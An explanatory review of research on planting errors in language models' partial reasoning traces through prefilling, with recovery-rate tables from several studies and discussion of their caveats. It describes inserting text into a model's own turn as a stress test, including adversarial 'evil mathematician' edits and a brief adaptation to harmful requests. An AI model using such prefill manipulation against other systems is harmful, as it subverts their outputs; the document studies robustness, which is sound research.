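# Whether reasoning models detect and repair errors planted in their own partial traces

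## What does it mean to plant an error in a model's reasoning?

Planting an error is a way of testing whether a language model corrects its own mistakes. Researchers interrupt a model partway through a problem, insert a wrong number or a false step into the text so far, and let the model continue. Sometimes the model goes back and corrects the error, and sometimes it builds on it. The test is simple to run, but its results are hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

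### How a model continues text it did not write

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, including the user's question and its own reply, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. It cannot delete anything. If line two of a solution contains a wrong number, that number is still there when the model gets to line ten, and it affects the probability of everything in between. The model can repair the error only by writing more text, either saying that the number was wrong or using the right one from then on.

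Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer. This text, called the trace, usually sits between two special markers, and the answer comes after the second. Traces contain many phrases like "Wait, let me check that again", and researchers plant errors in large part to find out whether such checking finds and fixes mistakes.

One way to produce a reasoning model is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts problems with known answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-documented case is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. An early version called R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to imitate. It was rewarded only for accuracy and for keeping to the required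 format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. The model was not rewarded specifically for writing "Wait" or for finding a mistake, so training reinforced these habits only to the extent that they accompanied right answers.

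In distillation, by contrast, developers use ordinary supervised training to teach a smaller model to reproduce, word for word, traces written by a large reasoning model. The small model gets no reward for being right and learns to imitate the traces, including their self-checks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the other small models that carry the R1 name were trained this way. *Brief analysis* notes that they did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Distillation could complicate the study of self-correction, because a model might learn the phrases used in checking more readily than the skill itself.

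Experimenters put an error into the model's own text by prefilling. A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single string, with markers showing where each user or model turn begins. The experimenter writes the opening of the model's turn and leaves the turn unclosed, so the reply continues from where that text stops, as Anthropic's developer documentation explains. Apart from the markers, nothing in the string shows who wrote which words. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a nearly minimal example. The user asks for 1 + 1, the experimenter puts "The answer is 3." at the start of the model's turn, and the model ends its turn there. When the same sentence is in the user's message instead, the model objects and answers 2. This difference, here in a non-reasoning model, is an instance of what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot.

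With a reasoning model, the inserted text can go inside the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. Normally the model takes a question *q* and produces a trace *c*, then an answer *a*. In the experiment, the researchers insert text *e*, which contains an error, directly after the marker that opens the thinking. The model then writes a continuation *c̃* and an answer *ã*, so the complete trace is *e* followed by *c̃*.

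Companies do not always allow this. Anthropic's documentation ruled out prefilling Claude models with extended thinking on, and Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept any prefilled text, according to a 2026 changelog entry from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

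### One test from start to finish

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in school and competition mathematics. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours each week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. This week she worked 45 hours, so she earned $400 for the first 40 hours and 5 × $12 = $60 for overtime, a total of $460.

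The model tested here was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, not a reasoning model (70B means 70 billion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers). The experimenters cut off its solution to the problem after 100 tokens. They gave this partial solution to a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, with instructions to introduce a single error that changed as little as possible and would lead to a wrong answer if the solution followed it. Llama 3.1 changed the overtime multiplier to 1.5, so the partial solution now gave the overtime rate as 1.5 × $10 = $15. The experimenters returned the altered text to Llama 3.3 as the start of its own reply, and it continued from there. Llama 3.1, given the correct answer, then graded the result.

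The planted line is plausible because its arithmetic is correct and time and a half is the usual overtime rate in the United States. It is wrong only because the question gives a different multiplier, so a model can catch it only by going back to the question. The errors that Phan and colleagues plant, such as "3 + 4 = 6", can be recognized as false without the question. A model could handle one kind of error well and the other badly.

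Accepting the $15 rate would give Eliza 5 × $15 = $75 for her overtime and a total of $475. Instead, Llama 3.3 wrote in its next sentence that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, then recomputed the rate as $12 and finished at $460. This is explicit correction, meaning that the answer is right and the model writes that something was wrong and fixes it. The fix can come late. In a problem about a tutor's earnings, Qwen 2.5 72B, also a non-reasoning model, used a planted rate of $12 an hour to reach a total of $156 before noting that the question gives $10 and redoing the whole calculation to get $130.

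If Llama 3.3 had instead multiplied 5 hours by $12 without mentioning the $15 just above, it would still have reached $460. That would be silent recovery. In one real case, a problem had ice cream in cartons of 15 servings, and the planted error changed the 15 to 20. Nemo 12B, a small non-reasoning model, divided 60 servings by 15 in the next line and got the right price of $16, but left the 20 uncorrected. In another case, the planted error was a minus sign between two weights that the solution should have added. Gemma 2 27B continued "125 pounds − 498 pounds" with "= 623 pounds", which is the correct total even though the equation is false.

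The $475 case is an example of error propagation. QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model, gave another clear example when the stub listed a download speed as 5 GB a minute instead of 2. The model worked everything out correctly from that speed and answered 76 minutes, when the right answer is 160.

A model can also correct the planted error and still answer wrongly, so not every wrong answer is error propagation. In a problem about a pension, the planted error changed a yearly entitlement from 5% to 10%. Llama 3.3 flagged the 10% at once and restored the 5%. It then wrote down the correct figure of $25,000, rejected it after some confused reasoning about what the question meant, and answered $37,500.

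### Noticing, locating, repairing, and knowing who wrote it

Cases like the pension are a reason to be careful with the word "self-correction", which covers several abilities. Noticing an error means registering that something is wrong. A model might doubt that Eliza can earn $475 without knowing why. Locating the error means tracing it to the 1.5, and repairing it means replacing the 1.5 with 1.2 and carrying the change through to the total. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could correct errors only when told where they were, so a model that can repair an error may still fail to locate it.

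A few experimenters grade these steps separately. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), which uses small Sudoku puzzles among its tasks, cuts a solution off just after its first wrong step and lets the model continue. It then checks whether the next step acknowledges the error and whether the step after that correctly replaces the wrong one. In these experiments, a correct replacement never appeared without an acknowledgement before it. That pattern doesn't always hold, because in the ice-cream case the right number appeared without any acknowledgement.

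Recognizing that someone else wrote the text is different from detecting or repairing an error in it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell tampered output from its own. They test it with matters of taste, which involve no error. For example, a model that reliably prefers indie games to blockbusters is given an opening that praises blockbusters, presented as its own writing. Models often drifted back to their usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. In other trials, they identified it as foreign and went along with it.

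The reverse combination appears in the mathematics experiments. In one of the solutions that Silver and colleagues print, QwQ caught a planted number, went back to the question, fixed the calculation and got the right answer. Along the way it wrote "I think I misread that," wrongly attributing the error to itself when Llama 3.1 405B had changed the number.

### Counting recoveries

The usual score for a planted-error test is a recovery ratio:

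recovery ratio = accuracy with the planted error ÷ accuracy without it

A model that solves 90 out of 100 problems when left alone and 45 with errors planted has a ratio of 0.5. This ratio helps compare strong models with weak ones. If one model falls from 95% to 55% and another from 45% to 5%, both lose 40 points, but the first keeps 58% of its successes and the second only 11%.

The ratio counts only final answers. Silver and colleagues explicitly told their grading model not to mark a solution down for errors in its reasoning. Open correction and silent recovery therefore score the same, and the pension solution scores the same as one that used the planted number without any correction, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model noticed half of the errors.

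It also matters whose text the experimenters alter. In an own-trace test, which the papers call on-policy, the model writes the beginning and the experimenters then change something in it, as they did with Eliza's overtime. In a foreign-trace, or off-policy, test, the beginning comes from another source. Silver and colleagues ran both kinds. For the foreign-trace version, Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the beginnings and the errors, so that every model continued from identical text. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write one error for each question and gave the same errors to all their models. Identical text makes the comparison between models fair, but its style is unfamiliar to each model, so a low score may reflect the style as much as the error. Own-trace tests mostly avoid this problem, although the planted words still come from another source.

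Researchers plant errors rather than wait for models to make their own because useful natural errors are scarce. Phan and colleagues looked for natural cases of error followed by recovery and found few. When the final answer was right, the trace was typically right throughout, and when the answer was wrong, the errors usually persisted to the end. In ordinary runs, at most 1.9% of cases had a wrong conclusion in the trace followed by a right answer. Finding errors that a model makes and then fixes within the trace would mean labelling every step of a great many traces, which they judged too expensive. Natural errors also differ from model to model, which makes comparisons unreliable.

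Tsui also objects that natural errors don't show whether a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected lacks the knowledge to fix it or fails to use knowledge it has. With a planted error, the experimenter can distinguish these cases by showing the model the same error in another setting and checking whether it can fix it there. However, planted errors are less realistic, and Silver and colleagues concede that errors written by another model may be artificially easy to spot.

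### Where the test came from

Planting errors in a model's reasoning is a technique older than reasoning models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. They had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, cut the text there, and let the original model continue. If the final answer changed, the model was probably using its reasoning. An unchanged answer counted against the model, because it might be ignoring what it wrote. Silver and colleagues would count an unchanged answer as a recovery if it was right, and the final answer alone does not show which interpretation is correct. Lanham's results varied widely by task. On a scale that is roughly the share of answers that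 changed, averaged over the position of the mistake, algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07. More recently, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) adapts this kind of edit to test whether automatic judges of mathematical solutions spot corrupted reasoning.

Researchers studied self-correction separately, and for a while their results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense after a single round. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide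 when to stop reviewing, which kept models from changing answers that were already right. When the correct answers weren't used this way, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached much the same conclusion in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on a few tasks where checking an answer is unusually easy. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training for the purpose. Models could revise their answers well enough when given good feedback, but they had trouble noticing and locating the errors themselves.

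OpenAI later wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its reasoning model o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning, and Kamoi and colleagues added a section about this to their survey. The older results did not settle whether the claim was true, because Huang's models reviewed a finished answer when asked, while a reasoning model checks its work partway through without being asked. Silver and colleagues found some of this unprompted correction even in ordinary chat models, which fits poorly with the earlier pessimism about self-correction.

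## How often do reasoning models recover from one wrong step?

The strongest reasoning models recover from a single planted error at least about 90% of the time, while a small one may recover only slightly more than half the time. Most of the numbers come from two studies, whose results differ partly because they use different problems and alter the text in different ways.

### A wrong number in the opening

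Silver and colleagues, whose test produced the example of Eliza's overtime, ran seven models. Only two of these, R1 and QwQ 32B Preview, are reasoning models. Each model had one attempt at the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and at MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no planted error, with an error planted in the model's own 100-token opening, and with an error planted in an opening written by Llama 3.1 405B.

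| Model | GSM8K: no error | Own text | Foreign text | MATH-500: no error | Own text | Foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | | | | |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | | | |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
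| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |

When the error is in its own text, R1's recovery ratio on GSM8K is 89.3 ÷ 96.4 = 0.93. QwQ's is 0.70 and Llama 3.3's is 0.45, although the three models solve the problems almost equally well without a planted error.

R1's lead may reflect its size as well as its reasoning training, since it is more than nine times as large as the next largest model here. QwQ is a better test of reasoning training because it has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, and it still recovers far more often than either on GSM8K. Most of that advantage disappears on MATH-500, where the ratios are 0.72 for QwQ, 0.70 for Llama 3.3 and 0.63 for Qwen 2.5.

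Oddly, every model has a higher ratio on the harder problems. Gemma 2's ratio is 0.13 on GSM8K and 0.44 on MATH-500. Silver and colleagues note the pattern but don't explain it. One possibility is that 100 tokens cover much of a grade-school solution but only the start of a competition one, which leaves the model more chances to correct the error.

GSM8K is a popular public test, so a model may have seen a problem in training and could give the right answer from memory, regardless of the text above it. The experimenters therefore repeated the test on 100 variants from GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of GSM8K problems from templates. Most models recovered about as often on the variants as on the originals, and the experimenters concluded that the ability is general. The exception was R1, which scored 90.0% on the 100 originals and 80.0% on the variants when its own text contained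 an error, even though it did slightly better on the variants when there was no error. This is thin evidence, partly because some of R1's responses never arrived. Its score on the variants without an error was 98.4%, which is impossible with 100 answers but consistent with one failure in 61 to 64.

### QwQ and the foreign openings

QwQ's score of 24.0% on foreign text is the strangest result in the table. The errors in those openings were not especially hard, since Llama 3.3 did slightly better with them than with errors in its own text. After reading QwQ's continuations, Silver and colleagues attributed the score to the style of the openings. On its own, QwQ starts chattily ("So I've got this problem here") and goes on to question its work. Llama's openings are in textbook prose, and QwQ tended to continue in that style without stopping to check, which led it to accept the wrong download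 speed and answer 76 minutes. On this reading, the reinforcement learning tied QwQ's checking to a style of writing, and QwQ checks much less outside that style.

This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on an inspection of examples, and no experiment varied the style alone. The effect is also not absolute. In one problem, a runner does 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the foreign opening changed the 3 sprints to 5. QwQ followed the textbook format to a total of 900 metres, then wrote "Wait a minute, let me check that again" and corrected the total to 540. On MATH-500, its score was only 11 points lower with Llama's text than with its own. R1 lost 2 points on GSM8K and none on MATH-500, so not all reasoning models share the weakness.

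A technical problem may also have inflated these results. The experimenters ran most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. They chose hosts that seemed to support prefilling, but could not guarantee that it worked in every case. If a host closed the model's turn after the planted text, the model could start the problem afresh, and a right answer would be counted as a recovery. This possibility casts the most doubt on R1's high scores. In at least one printed solution, though, R1 seems to have continued from the planted text. In the problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the planted error changed "half" to "twice". The planted text broke off in the middle of a sentence that repeated the error, and R1 finished that sentence before it wrote "Wait, wait", went back to the question and answered 3 bolts.

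It is less clear whether R1's opening was inside its thinking section. R1's own printed openings sound like thinking ("Okay, let's see"), and a tidy solution follows the informal part, as it would after a trace. But Silver and colleagues never state where they put the corrupted text when they returned it. The placement matters more for the foreign openings, because if they were outside the thinking section, R1 might have been free to think through the problem from the beginning, which would be an easier test than continuing a faulty trace.

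### One altered step in a correct trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested reasoning models only, ran them on a much larger scale, and always altered the model's own trace. They started from traces that had led to the right answer. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and cut it at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. There they made one of seven changes and had the model continue eight times:

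- a correct next step by another model, Qwen 2.5 32B
- a paraphrase of the whole trace up to that point
- random characters scattered through the last step until it was unreadable
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the last step
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical "fact"
- the first sentence of a train of thought about something else, in place of the last step

Only the wrong step and the false fact are planted errors in the sense used here. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote both, under instructions to act as "an evil mathematician". One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The false fact inserted for this problem was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected this immediately and returned to the condition in the problem.

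The problems came from three domains: 600 from mathematics olympiads, 231 from university-level science and an Indian engineering entrance exam, and 326 logic puzzles. The nine models produced about 2.9 million continuations in total. The main score counts a problem as a success if at least 5 of the 8 continuations end in the right answer. This keeps a few unlucky continuations from counting as a failure, but it also overstates the reliability of a model that is right most of the time. If each continuation on a problem has an 80% chance of being right, at least 5 of 8 will be right 94% of the time.

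By this score, most models were close to the maximum in all three domains. The appendix to the paper by von Recum and colleagues also gives stricter figures for single continuations, which allow a comparison that the majority scores obscure. The correct next step serves as a control because it interrupts the trace in the same way but contains no error. The accuracy columns below give the percentage of right answers when the step is inserted 10% of the way through the trace. The last two columns give the average change in trace length.

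| Model | Olympiad: correct step | Olympiad: wrong step | Logic: correct step | Logic: wrong step | Length: correct step | Length: wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | +14% | +32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 93.1 | 0% | +9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.6 | +5% | +20% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 95.4 | +9% | +18% |
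| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.4 | +1% | +10% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.4 | +404% | +390% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 98.6 | +5% | +14% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | +6% | +9% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 | +8% | +16% |

The wrong step does very little harm. Compared with a correct step, it lowers accuracy by at most 4 points in every model except the smallest, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus does slightly better with the error. Much of the apparent failure to recover is ordinary unreliability. On the science problems, for example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gives the right answer 76% of the time after an early wrong step and only 80% of the time after a correct one.

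Larger models are generally more robust, and the 1.5B model is clearly the weakest. However, Llama-Nemotron-8B does better on the olympiad problems than the 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Von Recum and colleagues also find that early changes do more damage than late ones. When the wrong step moves from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on the olympiad problems rises from 91.7% to 99.0%, but with a correct step it rises almost as much, from 93.3% to 99.2%. An early cut leaves more of the problem to solve, so the model has more chances to go wrong for any reason. For the 1.5B model on the logic puzzles, the gap between a correct and a wrong step is 8 points at the earliest position and 10 at the latest, which gives no sign that an early error is harder to recover from.

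Some of the lowest accuracies followed changes that introduced no error. EXAONE-Deep-32B was right only 49% of the time on the olympiad problems when a sentence inserted early in the trace started a line of thought on an unrelated topic. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell to between 77% and 85% after an inserted paragraph of Wikipedia. Yet both models were right about 99% of the time after a wrong mathematical step. Paraphrasing, which also introduces no error, lowered accuracy in several models.

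### Why the rates are so high

QwQ-32B had a near-perfect record, while its preview version scored 66% on GSM8K, even though GSM8K is supposedly the easier material. The later release may be a better model, but the two experiments also differ in ways that favour QwQ-32B.

The most important caveat is that Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all the models had solved. This was reasonable, because a model's failure after an error means nothing if it could not solve the problem anyway. But a problem that a 1.5B model can solve is easy for a 32B model, which can simply redo the work after a wrong step. The selection excludes problems that a model solves only when everything goes well, where a wrong step would probably do the most harm. Suppose a model recovers on 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. Its recovery rate is 72.5% on an even mixture, but 95% if the hard problems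 are removed. The high rates therefore apply to problems well within a model's reach, and they probably overstate recovery on harder ones.

The errors also differ. Silver's experimenters changed a number or an operation in the opening, so the correct value might appear only in the question. In the second study, the wrong step followed a stretch of correct reasoning that stayed in the trace. By 90% of the way through a trace, the model may already have worked out the answer.

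Some of the "wrong" steps may have been correct. In the example printed in the paper, for the problem about the two-digit number, the step is that putting a 5 in front gives 500 plus the number, and that this is 12 less than nine times the number. That matches the problem exactly. Von Recum and colleagues describe checks that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but no similar check that the wrong steps were false. If many were actually correct, the small gap between wrong and correct steps is partly an artefact.

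### Repeated errors and borrowed traces

To test whether models can recover from repeated errors, the experimenters planted up to five wrong steps in the logic traces, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The strong models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, kept recovering, with both going from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B dropped from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5B model from 63.4% to 45.6%.

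Von Recum and colleagues also had one model write the first 30% of a trace, altered it, and had a different model continue. By the majority criterion, QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of the problems when it continued traces from the 1.5B model, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own. The 1.5B model succeeded on 67.1% with traces from QwQ-32B and 65.3% with its own. Changing the source of the trace shifted each model's score by only about two percentage points, and the researchers conclude that overall capability is the main factor in recovery.

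The swap in effect tests how a model handles another model's trace. QwQ-32B handles it easily, whereas QwQ Preview failed on Llama's openings. The two results are compatible if the style of the trace is what matters, because the borrowed traces here came from other reasoning models, which write out their reasoning in much the same way. QwQ-32B might also cope with textbook prose, but the swap doesn't test that.

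### The cost in extra reasoning

Recovery takes extra text, which adds time and expense. Von Recum and colleagues report that some kinds of interference lengthen traces by more than 200% on average across all nine models, but the largest increases come from irrelevant text. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the 1.5B model's traces by 665% and QwQ-32B's by 167%.

Planted errors lengthen traces much less. Averaged over all nine models, a wrong step makes a trace 58% longer, but about three quarters of that increase comes from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its traces grew about fivefold whether the inserted step was wrong or right, so the error does not explain the growth. Without Phi, the average increase is 16% after a wrong step and 6% after a correct one, so the error adds only about a tenth to the length. False facts add a little more, from 11% for EXAONE-Deep-32B to 66% for the 1.5B model.

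### Finding the wrong step

These recovery rates are hard to reconcile with an older finding that language models often fail to locate reasoning errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a test that asks a model to name the first wrong step in a trace or state that there is none. The test uses 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2, a non-reasoning model, on five simple tasks such as sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the mistakes in the bracket task. GPT-4 did best of the five models in the original study but was right only 52.9% of the time.

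In that title, "correct" means replacing the faulty step. Tyen and colleagues deleted the step they knew was wrong, had PaLM 2 write a different one and let it finish. This turned between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers into right ones, depending on the task, roughly two to three and a half times as many as replacing a random step did. But PaLM 2 never had to deal with the faulty step, as a model that continues from a planted error does.

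Von Recum and colleagues reran the benchmark on reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of traces in which each model found the right location. It also includes two sets of GPT-4 figures from the original study.

| Model | Brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | | |
| GPT-4, whole trace at once | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
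| GPT-4, one step at a time | 44.3 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 65.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.3 | 14.0 | 70.8 | 54.7 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 53.2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The best reasoning models clearly outperform GPT-4, but the improvement is smaller than it appears in the rerun, which uses the GPT-4 baseline from asking about the whole trace at once. When Tyen's team asked GPT-4 about each step separately, it matched QwQ-32B on logical deduction. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so comparing them is a fairer way to judge what reasoning training adds. The reasoning version is far better at word sorting, brackets and logical deduction, but no better at arithmetic or tracking objects.

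R1-Distill-Llama-8B finds the first mistake in only 14% of the logical deduction traces and 10% of the bracket traces. Yet on logic puzzles that include both kinds of task, it reaches the right answer at least 90% of the time after a planted wrong step. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the model had already solved these puzzles, while the benchmark requires it to find the exact wrong step in another model's muddled reasoning. Still, a model can rework a problem and get the right answer without being able to identify the wrong step. Similarly, in one word-sorting trace with no planted error, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of the order at the fourth step but put all four words in the right place in its final list.

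## When do models follow planted reasoning instead of repairing it?

Reasoning models that recover from a single wrong step often fail when the trace opens with planted text about a different question, or when the planted text runs all the way to a wrong answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models lost up to 92% of their original accuracy, which would take a model from 75% to 6%. Von Recum and colleagues report near-perfect recovery, but they planted very different text.

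### Four kinds of unhelpful opening

Yang and colleagues put their text at the start of the thinking section and let the model continue. They mainly tested five R1-Distill reasoning models, from 7B to 70B. The 2,064 questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, two of multiple-choice science questions and one of programming tasks.

The first kind of opening was rambling that sounds like reasoning but has no content. The researchers assembled 15 such passages by hand from stock phrases in real traces, with lines such as "Let me check that. I know the answer to this."

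Each irrelevant opening was a trace that an R1-Distill model had written for a different question. The reasoning for a polynomial problem might begin with a discussion of photosynthesis. Every step of that discussion may be sound, so the model has no error to correct and must instead drop the text and start on the real question.

Misdirecting openings are closer to the original question. They come from R1-Distill models' solutions to versions that OpenAI's o4-mini had altered slightly to change the answer. One original question gives the values of a fifth-degree polynomial *p* at the whole numbers from 2 to 7 and asks for *p*(8). The altered version has a third-degree polynomial and asks for *p*(6). As with Eliza's overtime rate, a model can catch the error only by going back to the original question.

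The last kind was a complete wrong solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was too error-prone to be tested itself, attempted each question five times at a setting that makes output more random. The researchers discarded any question it got right all five times and kept one wrong trace for each of the other 1,240. The trace for the polynomial question ends with a confident answer of 1/9, but the right answer is 3/56.

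To study the effect of length, Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting traces to 10%, 33% and 66% of their full length. They left the wrong solutions whole because a cut might have removed the error.

### Recognizing bad reasoning and recovering from it

Before testing recovery, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models could recognize the same texts as unhelpful. They showed each model a question and a trace and asked for a yes-or-no judgment. Most models did well on rambling, irrelevant and misdirecting text, and the large ones were almost perfect on irrelevant text, but all of them did badly on wrong solutions. They were worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the same question from scratch, and they approved correct solutions much more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. This suggests a bias towards approving any trace about the right question.

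All these kinds of opening lowered performance when placed in the models' own thinking. Irrelevant text, wrong solutions and full-length misdirecting traces caused the largest losses. The losses from wrong solutions are unsurprising, since the models could not reliably recognize them. The losses from irrelevant text are more puzzling, because models almost always recognize such text when asked but often continue it when it appears in their own trace.

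Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify bad reasoning does not transfer to recovering from it, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. The recognition prompt asked whether the trace had solved the given question or a different one, which practically points to the flaw, while the recovery test included no such hint. The models may be able to identify bad reasoning but not do so unprompted. Adding a general instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts was not enough to change this, as accuracy changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

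The researchers also read 30 successes and 30 failures by R1-Distill-Llama-70B after short irrelevant openings. In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued the planted line of thought. In the other two, it returned to the real question but then made a mistake. All but one of the failures contained at least one moment of re-evaluation, but the model was re-examining its work on the wrong question.

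Among the successes, the model detected the mismatch in 16 cases. In one of these, it wrote, "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." In nine more, it failed to recover in the thinking section but solved the problem from scratch in the final response. The remaining five were lucky guesses, for instance on multiple-choice questions.

### Does a larger model help?

Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better at recognizing unhelpful text but worse at recovering from short irrelevant openings. With an opening cut to 10% of its length, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. The pattern weakened as the irrelevant text got longer, and model size made little difference with full-length traces. The smallest models were also the least likely to give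 harmful answers when the researchers adapted the test to harmful requests.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found something similar in a broader set of 15 reasoning models. They interrupted a model's correct trace with part of a trace the same model wrote for a different question. The main mathematics comparison used only questions that all 15 models solved eight times out of eight, so question difficulty should have had little effect. Recovery rates still ranged from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary mathematics score but recovered only 33.4% of the time.

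Size alone does not explain this range. Among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, the 1.5B version recovered 60.6% of the time, the 7B version 73.5% and the 32B version 69.8%. The models tested also differ in training, which probably accounts for much of the variation. LIMO-32B, for example, learned to reason from just 817 examples.

Larger models clearly handle arithmetic errors better. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, altered in five ways, with 100 problems for each. The table shows the average accuracy loss and the loss for Ministral 3B, the smallest model. The last column estimates how much the recovery ratio rises when a model is ten times as large.

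| Change to the partial solution | Average loss (points) | Ministral 3B loss (points) | Rise in ratio per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equation with a wrong result | 18.0 | 58 | 0.194 |
| A result in different units | 8.6 | 33 | 0.065 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0.031 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 | 0.006 |

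A wrong calculation result is the type of error most similar to those planted in earlier experiments. In one problem, the partial solution added 42 buttons to 14 and got 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, halved the 54 and answered 27. Errors like this lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 95% to 39%, but GPT-5.2's only from 99% to 92%.

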